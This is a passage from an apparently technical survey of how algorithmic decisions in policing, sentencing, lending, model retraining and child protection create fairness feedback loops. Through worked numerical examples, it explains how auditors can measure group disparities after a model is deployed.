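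Whether patrols raise or lower an area's predicted risk depends on which crimes the software uses as data. If patrols prevent burglaries, police record fewer of them, the predicted risk falls and the software sends officers elsewhere. This feedback limits itself, although it can make a dangerous place look safe. If patrols lead to more calls about gunshots, the predicted risk rises and officers return. The department used gunshot calls but not traffic incidents. If it had included them, officers' decisions about whom to stop would have influenced where they were sent next.

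Jabri therefore provides good evidence that patrols change the records, and her comparison is more useful here than the Los Angeles trial, even though it was not randomised. The records changed partly because people actually committed fewer crimes where they expected to meet the police. But she did not measure how much the new records altered later maps. Only the simulations follow the loop through many rounds, and no study described here tracked whether a real department's maps drifted away from actual crime.

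### Risk carried from one sentence to the next

A sentence stays on a person's court record and can affect how a judge sees them years later. Laufer (2021), in *Beyond Validity*, studied this using 12,066 court dockets from Philadelphia in 2011. Judges did not use an algorithm to choose sentences, so the feedback in the data comes from human decisions. Laufer calculated each defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, and compared defendants with similar risk factors and charges but different sentences. Those who received longer sentences spent significantly more time incarcerated for later cases, which he counted for up to two years after release.

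Judges may have given longer sentences to people who seemed dangerous in ways the scores did not capture. The sentence would then be a sign of risk rather than a cause of later punishment. Laufer cites a stronger study from Michigan, which used the random assignment of judges and found that a prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment by 18–19%. Several other studies he cites found little or no effect on later offending. Both results could be right, because imprisonment can rise even if offending does not. A person can return to prison for breaking the terms of release, and sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for people with a record.

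In a standard validation study of a risk tool, researchers take one group of scored defendants and check who is arrested again within a year or two. Laufer argues that this method cannot detect a bias that grows over several decisions. Suppose judges jail 25% of group A and 30% of group B at a first conviction for the same conduct, and that in both groups each earlier jail sentence adds 20 percentage points to the chance of jail next time.

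| Conviction | Group A jailed | Group B jailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.0% | 30.0% | 5.0 points |
| Second | 30.0% | 36.0% | 6.0 points |
| Third | 36.0% | 43.2% | 7.2 points |
| Fourth | 43.2% | 51.8% | 8.6 points |

A researcher who compares defendants with the same number of earlier sentences will find a five-point gap each time. If judges treated the groups alike from the second conviction onward, the researcher would find no bias, but group B would still be jailed slightly more often because of its record.

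Laufer used an urn model to simulate longer sequences and found that a bias too small to detect in a single decision could grow into a visible difference between groups. As in the policing simulations, the result depends on how strongly one decision affects the next, and the Philadelphia data provide only a rough estimate of that effect.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

In policing and sentencing, a model's decision influences what people later record. When developers train a model on text, images or labels produced by an earlier model, the earlier model's output is itself the training data. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the internet, where much of the content now comes from models.

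Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated this over many generations. In one set-up, each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. In another, each image generator learned from the previous generator's images. When they combined the two on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Unfairness could develop even when the original data were balanced.

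Small groups are vulnerable partly because random sampling can leave them out. If a group makes up 1% of a generator's images and a developer samples 100 of them to train the next one, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody from that group. The next generator then has no examples of the group to learn from, and later generators cannot recover what is missing. Wyllie and colleagues reduced the harm by choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label was represented. This requires knowing each example's group.

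Such a decline is not inevitable. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that the loop is more stable when a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data, and when people label more of the new data. Suppose 60% of the ambiguous photographs in a dataset are labelled "woman". A model that gives this label to 60% of similar new photographs keeps the share the same, while one that always chooses the more likely label gives it to 100% of them and raises the share.

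Including human data in each training set limits how much a gap can grow from one model to the next. If each model widens the gap in its training data by δ percentage points, and a fixed share h of every new training set comes from people, the excess over the gap in the human data eventually settles at δ/h. If δ is two points, the excess settles at four points when half of the data are human and at 20 points when a tenth are, but it keeps growing when none are.

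Language models can show the same pattern. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model (half a billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it produce new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process five times. In some runs the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in others it wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. They also compared training the same model continuously with starting from a fresh copy each round.

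To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and one alternative. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's true positive rates for men and women, then took the square root of the average squared difference across professions.

| Training data after the first round | Highest later gap | Gap in the last round |
|---|---|---|
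| Completed biographies, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New biographies, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Completed biographies, fresh copy | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, fresh copy | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human-written biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 |

All of the runs started from a gap of 13.2. The comparison with human-written text shows that repeated training alone did not widen the gap. For some professions, the gap changed much more than the average. In the first row, the model initially recognised male attorneys 20 percentage points more often than female ones when the alternative was "paralegal", and by the last round the difference was 49 points.

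The apparent recovery in the second row happened because the model became worse. Its score on a four-choice general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and it identified fewer professions correctly. Guessing closes the gap because random answers don't depend on a person's group.

The results from Proskurina and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that bias grows before a model's general ability declines much, a pattern that would make fairness tests a useful early warning. In the first row, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in one round while the knowledge score hardly moved. But the largest increase came in the fourth round, after the score had already dropped from 42% to 36%. The score also fell when the model trained only on human-written text, so synthetic data cannot fully explain the decline. The gap for some professions fluctuated between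 rounds, and each round has only one figure, with no margin of error. Results might differ for larger models, or if developers filter synthetic text before using it.

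## How decisions change the people being judged

A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score and can borrow more easily next time, while one who defaults gets a worse score. A bank that adopts a fairness criterion changes who gets loans, and therefore how the groups' credit scores compare when people apply again. This can happen even if every record is accurate, unlike in the policing example, where patrols distorted the records.

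### A one-step model of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask whether fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect. Their model covers a single round of decisions. Each applicant has a score x and repays with probability ρ(x), which depends on the score but not on the applicant's group. The bank's expected profit from a loan is

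u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

where u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋ is the loss on a default, written as a negative number. The borrower's expected change in score has the same form:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The change in a group's mean score is the sum, over all scores x, of Δ(x) times the share of the group that has score x and receives a loan. People the bank refuses keep the same score.

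Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The bank earns one unit of profit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default. Group B, the disadvantaged group, has 100 members.

| Members of group B | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
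| 70 | 0.5 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

If the bank lends to the safest applicants first, the group's mean score depends on how far down the list it goes.

| Share of group B that gets loans | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 |
| 30% | +6.75 |
| 40% | +3.0 |
| 80% | −12.0 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while new borrowers gain on average, peaks at 30% in this example, and then falls, because each further borrower is less likely to repay. Above 48%, the group's mean score ends up lower than before the loans, which they call active harm. Relative harm means that the mean score is lower than it would have been if the bank had maximised profit.

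A bank interested only in profit would lend to 10% of group B. With these numbers, the bank needs a repayment probability of at least 80% to break even, while a borrower benefits on average at 67% or above. The bank would therefore not lend to the 20 people who would benefit from a loan but would cost it money. Lending to 40% of the group would raise its mean score by 3 points, which counts as relative harm because the profit-only policy would raise it by 5.25.

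### What equal lending rates do

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank keeps raising that share as long as the extra profit from group A exceeds the extra loss from group B, so the result depends on the size of each group and on how many good borrowers group A has.

Suppose some members of group A repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. Once the lending rate shared by both groups passes 30%, each additional loan earns an average of 0.5 units in group A and loses an average of 1.5 in group B. Raising the rate further is profitable only if group A is more than three times as large as group B.

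| Group B's share of all applicants | Good borrowers in group A | Common lending rate | Change in group B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 80% | 10% | +5.25 |
| 25% to 50% | 80% | 30% | +6.75 |
| Less than 25% | 40% | 40% | +3.0 |
| Less than 25% | 80% | 80% | −12.0 |

The same rule can therefore give group B its best possible result or harm the group. A small minority is most at risk, because the bank can easily absorb losses on a few bad loans to keep lending to the majority. The rule can also hurt group A. In the first row, the bank refuses most of group A's good borrowers to avoid lending more to group B.

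Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can be better or worse for group B than demographic parity. Suppose 80% of group A are good borrowers. If group B makes up 23% of applicants, the bank lends to 30% of group B under equal opportunity, the best rate for that group, and to 80% under demographic parity. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, the bank lends to 86% of the group under equal opportunity, which lowers the group's mean score by about 14 points, slightly more than demographic parity does.

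Liu and colleagues prove that neither criterion is better in every setting. Their main results, in words, are:

- A bank that maximises profit never causes active harm, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.
- Demographic parity causes active harm if lending to group B at group A's most profitable rate would lower group B's mean score, and group B is a small enough share of the population. A similar result holds for equal opportunity.
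- Either criterion can also leave group B better off than profit maximisation would, for some range of group sizes, if the bank's most profitable rate for group B is low enough compared with its rate for group A.
- Suppose the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group B's are lower by a fixed amount, and the chance of repaying rises in a straight line with the score. If lending to everyone above group B's own average would raise that average, then equal opportunity avoids active harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it.

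Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 40% of group B repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, while 60% of group A repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.7. A bank that maximises profit lends to 40% of group B and 60% of group A. Its true positive rate is 86% in group B but 66% in group A, because it refuses many people in group A who would have repaid. If group B is a minority, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut lending to group B from 40% to about 31% of its members.

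The first result also depends on the bank having more to lose from a default than the borrower does, relative to what each gains from repayment. This is plausible for a bank that lends a large sum at modest interest. But a lender that charges high fees might lose only half as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It would then profit from lending to everyone in the original group B, which would lower the group's mean score by 19.5 points even without a fairness rule.

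### If refusal also does harm

The model's most important assumption is that a refusal leaves the applicant no worse off. Liu and colleagues note that a rejected application can lower a real credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. The effect on someone's life may be larger, since a person refused a car loan may be unable to get to work, and a person refused medical treatment may get sicker. The assumption therefore matters more when the model is used to describe well-being in general.

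Liu and colleagues explain how to add a cost of refusal. The table applies two such costs to the original group B.

| Share of group B that gets loans | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 10 points | Refusal costs 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | −3.75 | −30.75 |
| 30% | +6.75 | −0.25 | −21.25 |
| 40% | +3.0 | −3.0 | −21.0 |
| 80% | −12.0 | −14.0 | −20.0 |

If a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, the group's mean score falls at every approval rate, so a bank that maximises profit now causes active harm. An approval rate of 30% is still best for the group. If a refusal lowers the score by 40 points, even a loan that will probably go badly does less harm than a refusal, and the most generous of the four policies becomes the least harmful. Anyone who cites this model against demographic parity therefore needs evidence that refusals do little harm in the case at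 hand.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to test whether fairness criteria could cause harm with realistic scores. They estimated how scores were distributed among Black and white people and how often people with each score repaid. They counted a person as having defaulted if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They set the Black share of the two groups combined at 18%, based on national population figures.

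When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend to so many Black applicants that their mean credit score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects on the group's mean score, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered it. A bank facing that larger loss approves fewer white applicants, so matching their approval rate requires fewer risky loans to Black applicants.

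The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points in the worked example, lending to 80% of group B would raise the group's mean score by 12 points instead of lowering it by 12. The experiment is good evidence that active harm is possible with real score distributions, but it does not establish that any bank's lending has caused it.

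Errors in the scores can also change the result. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that systematically underestimates a group's scores will lend to too few of its members, whether it maximises profit or follows demographic parity. The same holds for equal opportunity if the errors meet an extra condition. When a group's scores are underestimated, a rule that increases lending is more likely to help it. For instance, if the 70 people rated at 0.5 would actually repay with probability 0.7, lending to 80% of group B would raise its mean score by 10.5 points. The case for demographic parity is therefore stronger where there is good reason to think the records understate a group's ability to repay.

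Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't compare the groups. The bank decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then makes the loans that raise group B's mean score most within that budget. In the example, the bank would add only the 20 people who repay with probability 0.7, at an expected cost of 10 units. With a budget of 5 units, it would add 10 of them. This avoids loans that are likely to hurt the borrower, but the bank has to predict how a loan will affect each person, which is harder than predicting repayment.

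### Models that change the outcomes they predict

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases in which a model influences the outcomes it predicts. They found conditions under which repeated retraining brings such a model to an equilibrium, where further retraining no longer changes it.

Suppose a bank sets its interest rate according to the default rate its model predicts, and higher interest causes more defaults. Suppose also that the actual default rate is 5% plus half the predicted rate. If the model first predicts 5%, 7.5% of borrowers default. After retraining, it predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 10%.

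Now suppose people in another group have less money to spare, so their default rate is 5% plus 70% of the predicted rate. Their rate settles at about 17%. The bank's pricing creates the whole difference between the groups, because both would default at a rate of 5% if the bank charged no extra interest for risk. But after retraining, the model predicts both groups' default rates correctly, so an auditor who checked its calibration would find nothing wrong.

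A model can also become unfair because people use it to help someone. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts whether applicants will become homeowners. In group A, 80% of applicants have high incomes, compared with 60% in group B. Without a loan, 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, raising these figures to 98% and 81%. At first, the lender approves 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants in both groups.

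Suppose a model predicts that only people with high incomes will own homes, and it is equally reliable for groups A and B. Loan officers see its predictions and decide to help low-income applicants in group B, raising their approval rate from 30% to 90%.

| Low-income applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Become homeowners, before the change | 45% | 45% |
| Become homeowners, after the change | 45% | 76% |
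| Negative predictions that are correct, before | 55% | 55% |
| Negative predictions that are correct, after | 55% | 24% |

An auditor would now find a 31-point gap in the reliability of negative predictions, even though the model and the applicants are the same as before. The gap appeared because more people in the disadvantaged group bought homes, so a metric meant to detect unfairness got worse as the groups' outcomes became more equal.

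Mishler and Dalmasso prove that changes in how people act on predictions can alter error rates and predictive values, but not demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes. For example, a hospital might give extra care to patients whom a model flags. If the care works, many of those patients stay well and count as false positives. A group that responds better to the care will seem to have more false alarms.

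Their solution is to define fairness by what would happen under a fixed baseline decision, such as refusing the loan. In the example, 70% of low-income applicants in each group would not become homeowners without a loan, and the loan officers' decisions don't affect that figure. But an auditor can't observe what would have happened to a borrower without the loan and has to estimate it, with the same difficulties as for other missing outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso also assume that the applicants stay the same. Over several rounds of lending, earlier loans would change people's incomes, scores and chances of becoming homeowners without a new loan.

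### Badly served users leave

People can also respond to a model by no longer using it, as Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues studied in 2018. For example, a developer who minimises a speech recogniser's average error has little reason to improve it for a small group of users with an unusual accent. If some of those users leave, the group contributes even less data to the next round of training, and the model may serve the remaining ones worse.

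Suppose a service has 800 users in group A and 200 in group B. Each group's error rate is 40% multiplied by the other group's share of users, and everyone who gets an error leaves at the end of the month.

| Month | Users in group A | Users in group B | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 8.0% | 32.0% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 736 | 136 | 6.2% | 33.8% | 10.5% |
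| 3 | 690 | 90 | 4.6% | 35.4% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 658 | 58 | 3.3% | 36.7% | 6.0% |

The average error rate halves in three months, mostly because the people with the highest error rate are leaving. A company that watched only the average would conclude that its product was improving. Testing each group separately would show the gap between the groups' remaining users, but not the 142 people in group B who have already left.

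### Simulating many rounds of lending

Researchers can rarely test such effects with existing credit data. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical dataset records one lender's decisions under one rule, so it cannot show how people would respond to a different one. Testing rules on real applicants would mean using some rules that the researchers expect to do harm.

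The studies of delayed effects discussed here rely on proofs and simulations, though some simulations start from real credit scores or census data. None of these studies followed real applicants to find out whether a fairness criterion changed their group's later scores. The closest field evidence covers individual steps in the process, such as the Michigan study in which a prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment.

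In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated repeated lending. According to Palit and colleagues, D'Amour's team found that the long-term result could not be predicted from one round, even in a simple model with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. A lender that equalized true positive rates in each round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while one that only maximized profit did not.

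Palit and colleagues added an effect in which people may apply less often after refusals. Their simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics taken from US census data. The men start out wealthier. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth, and people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has received more approvals. A lender learns a policy by trial and error. The table gives results, averaged over ten runs, for a learning method that accounts for how its approvals affect later applications.

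| Lender's goal | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap at the end | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The lender that aimed for equal true positive rates reached that goal early and then behaved much like the one that aimed only for profit. The wealth gaps under the two lenders differed little compared with the variation between runs. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period rose to between 5% and 7%, then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising. Equal true positive rates protect creditworthy women who apply, but not those who have stopped applying.

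The lender told to equalize wealth did so best, which is unsurprising because the simulation measured success by the same quantity. It also gave up about a third of the maximum profit, which a real lender might refuse to do unless the law required it. When the lender pursued the same goal with a simpler learning method that ignored the effect on applications, it overshot, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

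A default in Eutopia leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so lending too much can hurt only the lender. This rules out the active harm that Liu and colleagues found, and it is the main reason the two models disagree about the danger of generous lending. Real borrowers who default can lose savings or a home, so Eutopia probably makes generous lending look safer than it is.

### When feedback makes fairness easier

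The theorems on conflicting fairness criteria make an exception for groups with equal base rates. A developer cannot change the base rates in a fixed dataset, but Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, observe that a decision-maker whose policy influences people may be able to make the rates equal over time. In their model of hiring, workers decide whether to improve their skills based on the cost and on how much it would help them get hired.

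Suppose a job pays 200 units, and an employer hires 80% of skilled applicants and 50% of unskilled ones in both group A and group B. Becoming skilled raises a worker's chance of being hired by 30 percentage points, which adds 60 units to their expected pay. Workers train if training costs them less than 60 units. Training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 units in group A and from 0 to 200 in group B, so 60% of group A and 30% of group B become skilled.

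| | Group A | Group B | Group B if the employer pays half its training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Positive predictive value | 71% | 41% | 71% |

When error rates are equal, both groups have the same incentive to train, but group B still has fewer skilled workers because its training costs are higher. Once the employer shares those costs, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold, even though the employer still makes many mistakes.

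Somerstep and colleagues prove that a decision-maker with enough flexibility in how it remedies past inequality can reach a state where groups have equal base rates and the fairness criteria no longer conflict. Their result applies only after new workers have gradually replaced old ones. Until then, possibly for a whole generation of workers, the base rates differ and the criteria still conflict. The employer also has to know how workers will respond. If it overestimates the effect of its policy, it could spend money on it and still have unequal groups.

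Remedies like this can be expensive at first. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) count a decision as fair if the groups' mean scores afterward differ by no more than a set amount. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit a decision-maker could lose by meeting this condition, and prove that in a single round it can be close to 100%, even when the two groups are nearly identical.

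In the lending example, suppose group B makes up 20% of applicants and 80% of group A are good borrowers. A bank that maximises profit raises group A's mean score by 42 points and group B's by 5.25. If a rule forbids it to widen the gap between the groups' mean scores, its best option is to lend to only 10% of each group, which costs it 85% of its profit.

Jabbari and Wang show that simple investment policies can close the gap over many rounds at a low cost to the lender. These policies favor people who would gain from a loan even though the lender expects to lose money on it, such as the 20 people in group B who repay with probability 0.7. The bank loses an average of 0.5 units on each of these loans. If three such loans raise a borrower's chance of repaying to 0.9, the bank expects to recover its losses with the next three. A real bank might hesitate, because a borrower with an improved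 score could take the next loan from a competitor.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy also ends up costing the lender less. If a bank expects to just break even on an applicant, lending to them today costs it nothing on average. If the applicant repays, the bank can expect to profit from the next loan, and if the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse next time. A bank that refuses the first loan gives up the chance of that later profit. Lending slightly more generously than immediate profit justifies can therefore pay off once scores have changed.

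They tested this on the same credit data that Liu and colleagues used, with 500,000 simulated applicants. A default cost the lender five times its profit on a repaid loan. Scores rose by 75 points after repayment and fell by 150 after a default, but they also fell by 50 after a refusal. The fairness goal was to lower the rejection rate of whichever group had the highest. When the cutoff for Black applicants was lowered from about 655 to about 580 and the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same, the lender was no worse off in the next round and refused fewer Black applicants. When repayment raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, lowering the cutoff for Black applicants to about 550 had the same result.

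The lender no longer benefited when the goal was to equalize the two groups' rejection rates. That goal also raised the cutoff for white applicants, and the lost business outweighed the gain from Black applicants. So whether the lender profits from fairness depends partly on whether it equalizes the groups by approving more people in one or rejecting more in the other.

These results come with two qualifications. The comparison covers only the lender's costs after scores have changed, so it leaves out the cost of the extra loans in the first round. It also assumes that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, so a loan is better for the score than a refusal whenever the chance of repayment is above 44%. That threshold is 67% in the model where a refusal leaves the score unchanged. Generous lending therefore looks better for borrowers here than it did in Liu and colleagues' analysis.

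Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender can appear to do better because its applicants have become less likely to repay. In one simulation, repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's score, and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the lender put more weight on fairness, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. Yet the model's accuracy improved in the next round, because more of the people it rejected would have defaulted. When the researchers measured profits and losses on loans instead of accuracy, the improvement disappeared.

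## How to measure disparities after deployment

A snapshot audit tests a model on one set of cases from one period. It can't show how the model changed people's treatment, because that depends on how the office using the model would have treated the same people without it. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators need to estimate it from a comparison.

| Design | Data needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
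| Before and after launch, with a control group | Results by group from both periods, for cases the model affects and cases it doesn't | How the launch as a whole changed a gap |
| Randomised access to the model's advice | Which cases had the advice, with decisions and outcomes | How the advice changed decisions and errors |
| Staged rollout | Each office's start date and its results over time | How adoption changed an office's gap |
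| Following the same people | Records linked across years and agencies | How effects build up, and who drops out of the data |
| Continuous testing | A stream of outputs with each person's group, plus outcomes for error rates | Whether a lasting gap exists, but not its cause |

### Before and after a launch

Suppose one welfare office adopts a model and a similar office doesn't. The gap between two groups' approval rates falls from 12 points to 7 in the first office and from 11 to 9 in the second. The first office's gap would presumably have fallen by two points without the model, so the model's estimated effect is a reduction of three points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

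The estimate is right only if the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the tool. An evaluator can check whether the gaps changed together before the launch, but something else may still have affected the gap in one office afterwards. The control group can also be a type of case instead of another office. In Allegheny County, researchers used abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without its tool.

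The result is harder to interpret without an unaffected control group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes Albright's 2019 comparison of Black and white defendants in Kentucky, before and after the state required judges to consider a risk score. Before the law, judges released Black and white defendants without money bail at almost the same rate. Such releases became more common after the law, but the short-term increase was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants, by 30% among those rated low risk and 62% among those rated moderate risk. Because the law affected both groups, the comparison shows how the gap between them changed but not how much the law changed either group's treatment.

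It also doesn't identify the cause. After Albright adjusted for changes in each judge's behavior over time, the increase for Black defendants was still 25% smaller. But a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which Narayanan quotes, found similar increases for both groups within the same county. Albright's result suggests that individual judges treated the groups differently, while Stevenson's suggests that the difference came from where defendants lived. Kentucky's law also required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants unless they could justify doing otherwise, so neither study isolates the effect of the score.

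### Randomised access to a model's advice

In a randomised trial, chance determines which cases the decision-maker sees with the model's advice. This rules out other changes as an explanation for differences in the results. It also partly solves the selective labels problem, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without advice | With advice |
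|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 590 |
| Released, new offence | 140 | 130 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Let T be the number in each column who would commit no offence if released. The judge wrongly detained T − 560 people without advice and T − 590 with it. Nobody knows T, but random assignment makes it about the same in both columns, so the advice prevented about 30 wrong detentions. It also prevented 10 releases that led to an offence. Errors therefore fell by about 40 per 1,000 cases, or four percentage points, although the total number of errors is unknown.

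The same subtraction works within each group, so a trial can show whether the advice prevented more wrong detentions in one group than in the other. It can't show how large the remaining gap is, because T may differ between the groups. It can show whether each group's false positive rate rose or fell, but not by how much, because calculating that would require dividing by T.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 bail hearings from the Dane County trial. The advice, based on the Public Safety Assessment, was to require cash bail or to release the defendant without payment. The judge's decision matched the advice in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, but the judge's error rate hardly changed. Following the advice automatically would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent offences. The system tended to recommend cash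 bail for too many defendants who would have caused no trouble if released.

The results for particular groups are less stable. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found suggestive evidence that the advice led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky. Liu, Raji and colleagues later reported the same leniency towards women, but little effect on men and no significant difference by race.

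The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. A judge who tells a defendant about a high score could break this assumption, because the warning might change the defendant's behavior. Decision-makers may also pay more attention to a score during a study than they would in routine work. If they apply what they learn from the scores to cases without scores, the study will underestimate the effect.

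Evaluators also have to choose what to randomise. Child protection agencies often receive repeat reports about the same family, and if each report is randomised separately with equal odds, a family reported three times has an 87.5% probability of being in the group with scores at least once. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills therefore randomised households and kept each child in the same group for later reports. They assigned households through the mother, because children's living arrangements often changed.

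### Staged rollout

An agency that plans to introduce a model in every office can do so a few offices at a time, in random order, and use the offices still waiting as the control group. This suits models that change how a whole team works, since people can't easily ignore a tool that half their office uses.

The precision of a staged rollout depends heavily on the number of offices. With only eight offices, a new manager in one of them can distort the result, even if each office handles thousands of cases. If the agency starts with the most enthusiastic offices instead of choosing at random, their results may not apply to the rest. Once the last office has adopted the model, no control group is left for measuring effects that take years to appear.

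A common error is to use offices that already have the model as controls for those that adopt it later. Suppose the model narrows an office's gap by two points in its first year and by another four in its second. Office A starts in year one and office B in year two. During year two, A's gap narrows by four points and B's by two. An analyst who treats A as the control would conclude that the model widened B's gap by two points. Comparing B only with offices that have not yet adopted the model avoids this error.

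### Following the same people

An audit of this year's applicants leaves out people who have stopped applying. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a lender in year one. Two years later, 900 of them from group A and 500 from group B apply again, and the lender approves 60% of each group. The impact ratio for that year is 1.0. But as a share of the original applicants, 54% of group A and 30% of group B were approved, a ratio of 0.56. An evaluator who follows the original 2,000 people will find this gap, but will need interviews or further data to learn why people left.

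Following people over time can also show whether small differences accumulate, as in Laufer's example of repeated sentences. This requires linking records from different years and agencies. Grimon and Mills linked child protection files to hospital records by name, date of birth and sex. They obtained records from the whole state so that they wouldn't lose children who had moved, and 14% of the hospital visits they matched were outside the trial county.

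The researchers had little follow-up data on children who entered late in the trial, because the hospital records ended in June 2022, three months after the trial did. For children referred in the first year, who had more time to show an effect, workers' access to the score reduced the harm index by 0.062 standard deviations, compared with 0.050 for all children. The researchers had not planned this comparison. After the trial ended, workers could see scores for every newly reported child, including those in the control group, so in later data workers would have had access to scores for both groups.

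Linking records cannot fill in data that nobody collected. In the trial, ethnicity was missing for 34% of the children, which limits the conclusions we can draw about Hispanic families in particular.

### How many cases a comparison needs

All of these designs need enough people to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose the true false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

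n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. For rates of 10% and 12%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,840. These must all be people for whom the event did not happen.

| False positive rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 |
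| 10% and 11% | 14,750 |

Halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the number of people an auditor needs to detect it. Comparing true positive rates can take far more data than comparing false positive rates, because only people for whom the event happened count. If the event happens to 7% of people, an auditor needs about 4,100 people per group to detect a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 12%, but nearly 55,000 per group to detect a difference between true positive rates of 90% and 88%.

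More data on a large group can't make up for too little data on a small one. Even with unlimited data on a group with a 10% false positive rate, an auditor would need about 2,070 people from a group with a 12% rate to detect the difference. In a town with 300 such people a year, collecting that data would take nearly seven years.

Short pilots have the same problem. Amsterdam's pilot scored nearly 1,600 applications. If those had split evenly between two groups and none had needed investigating, the pilot could have reliably detected a gap between error rates of 10% and about 15%, but not a smaller one. Finding out whether a model *changed* a gap is harder because it requires estimating four error rates instead of two. Detecting a change of two percentage points takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a gap of two points.

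The 170 Black children in Grimon and Mills's trial were also too few for a precise comparison. If half were in each arm and teams would normally investigate 30% of them, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if access to the score altered that rate by at least about 20 percentage points. Because siblings share a decision, the change would actually have to be larger than that. A non-significant result in a group this small is therefore weak evidence about whether the model affected these children.

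### Testing continuously

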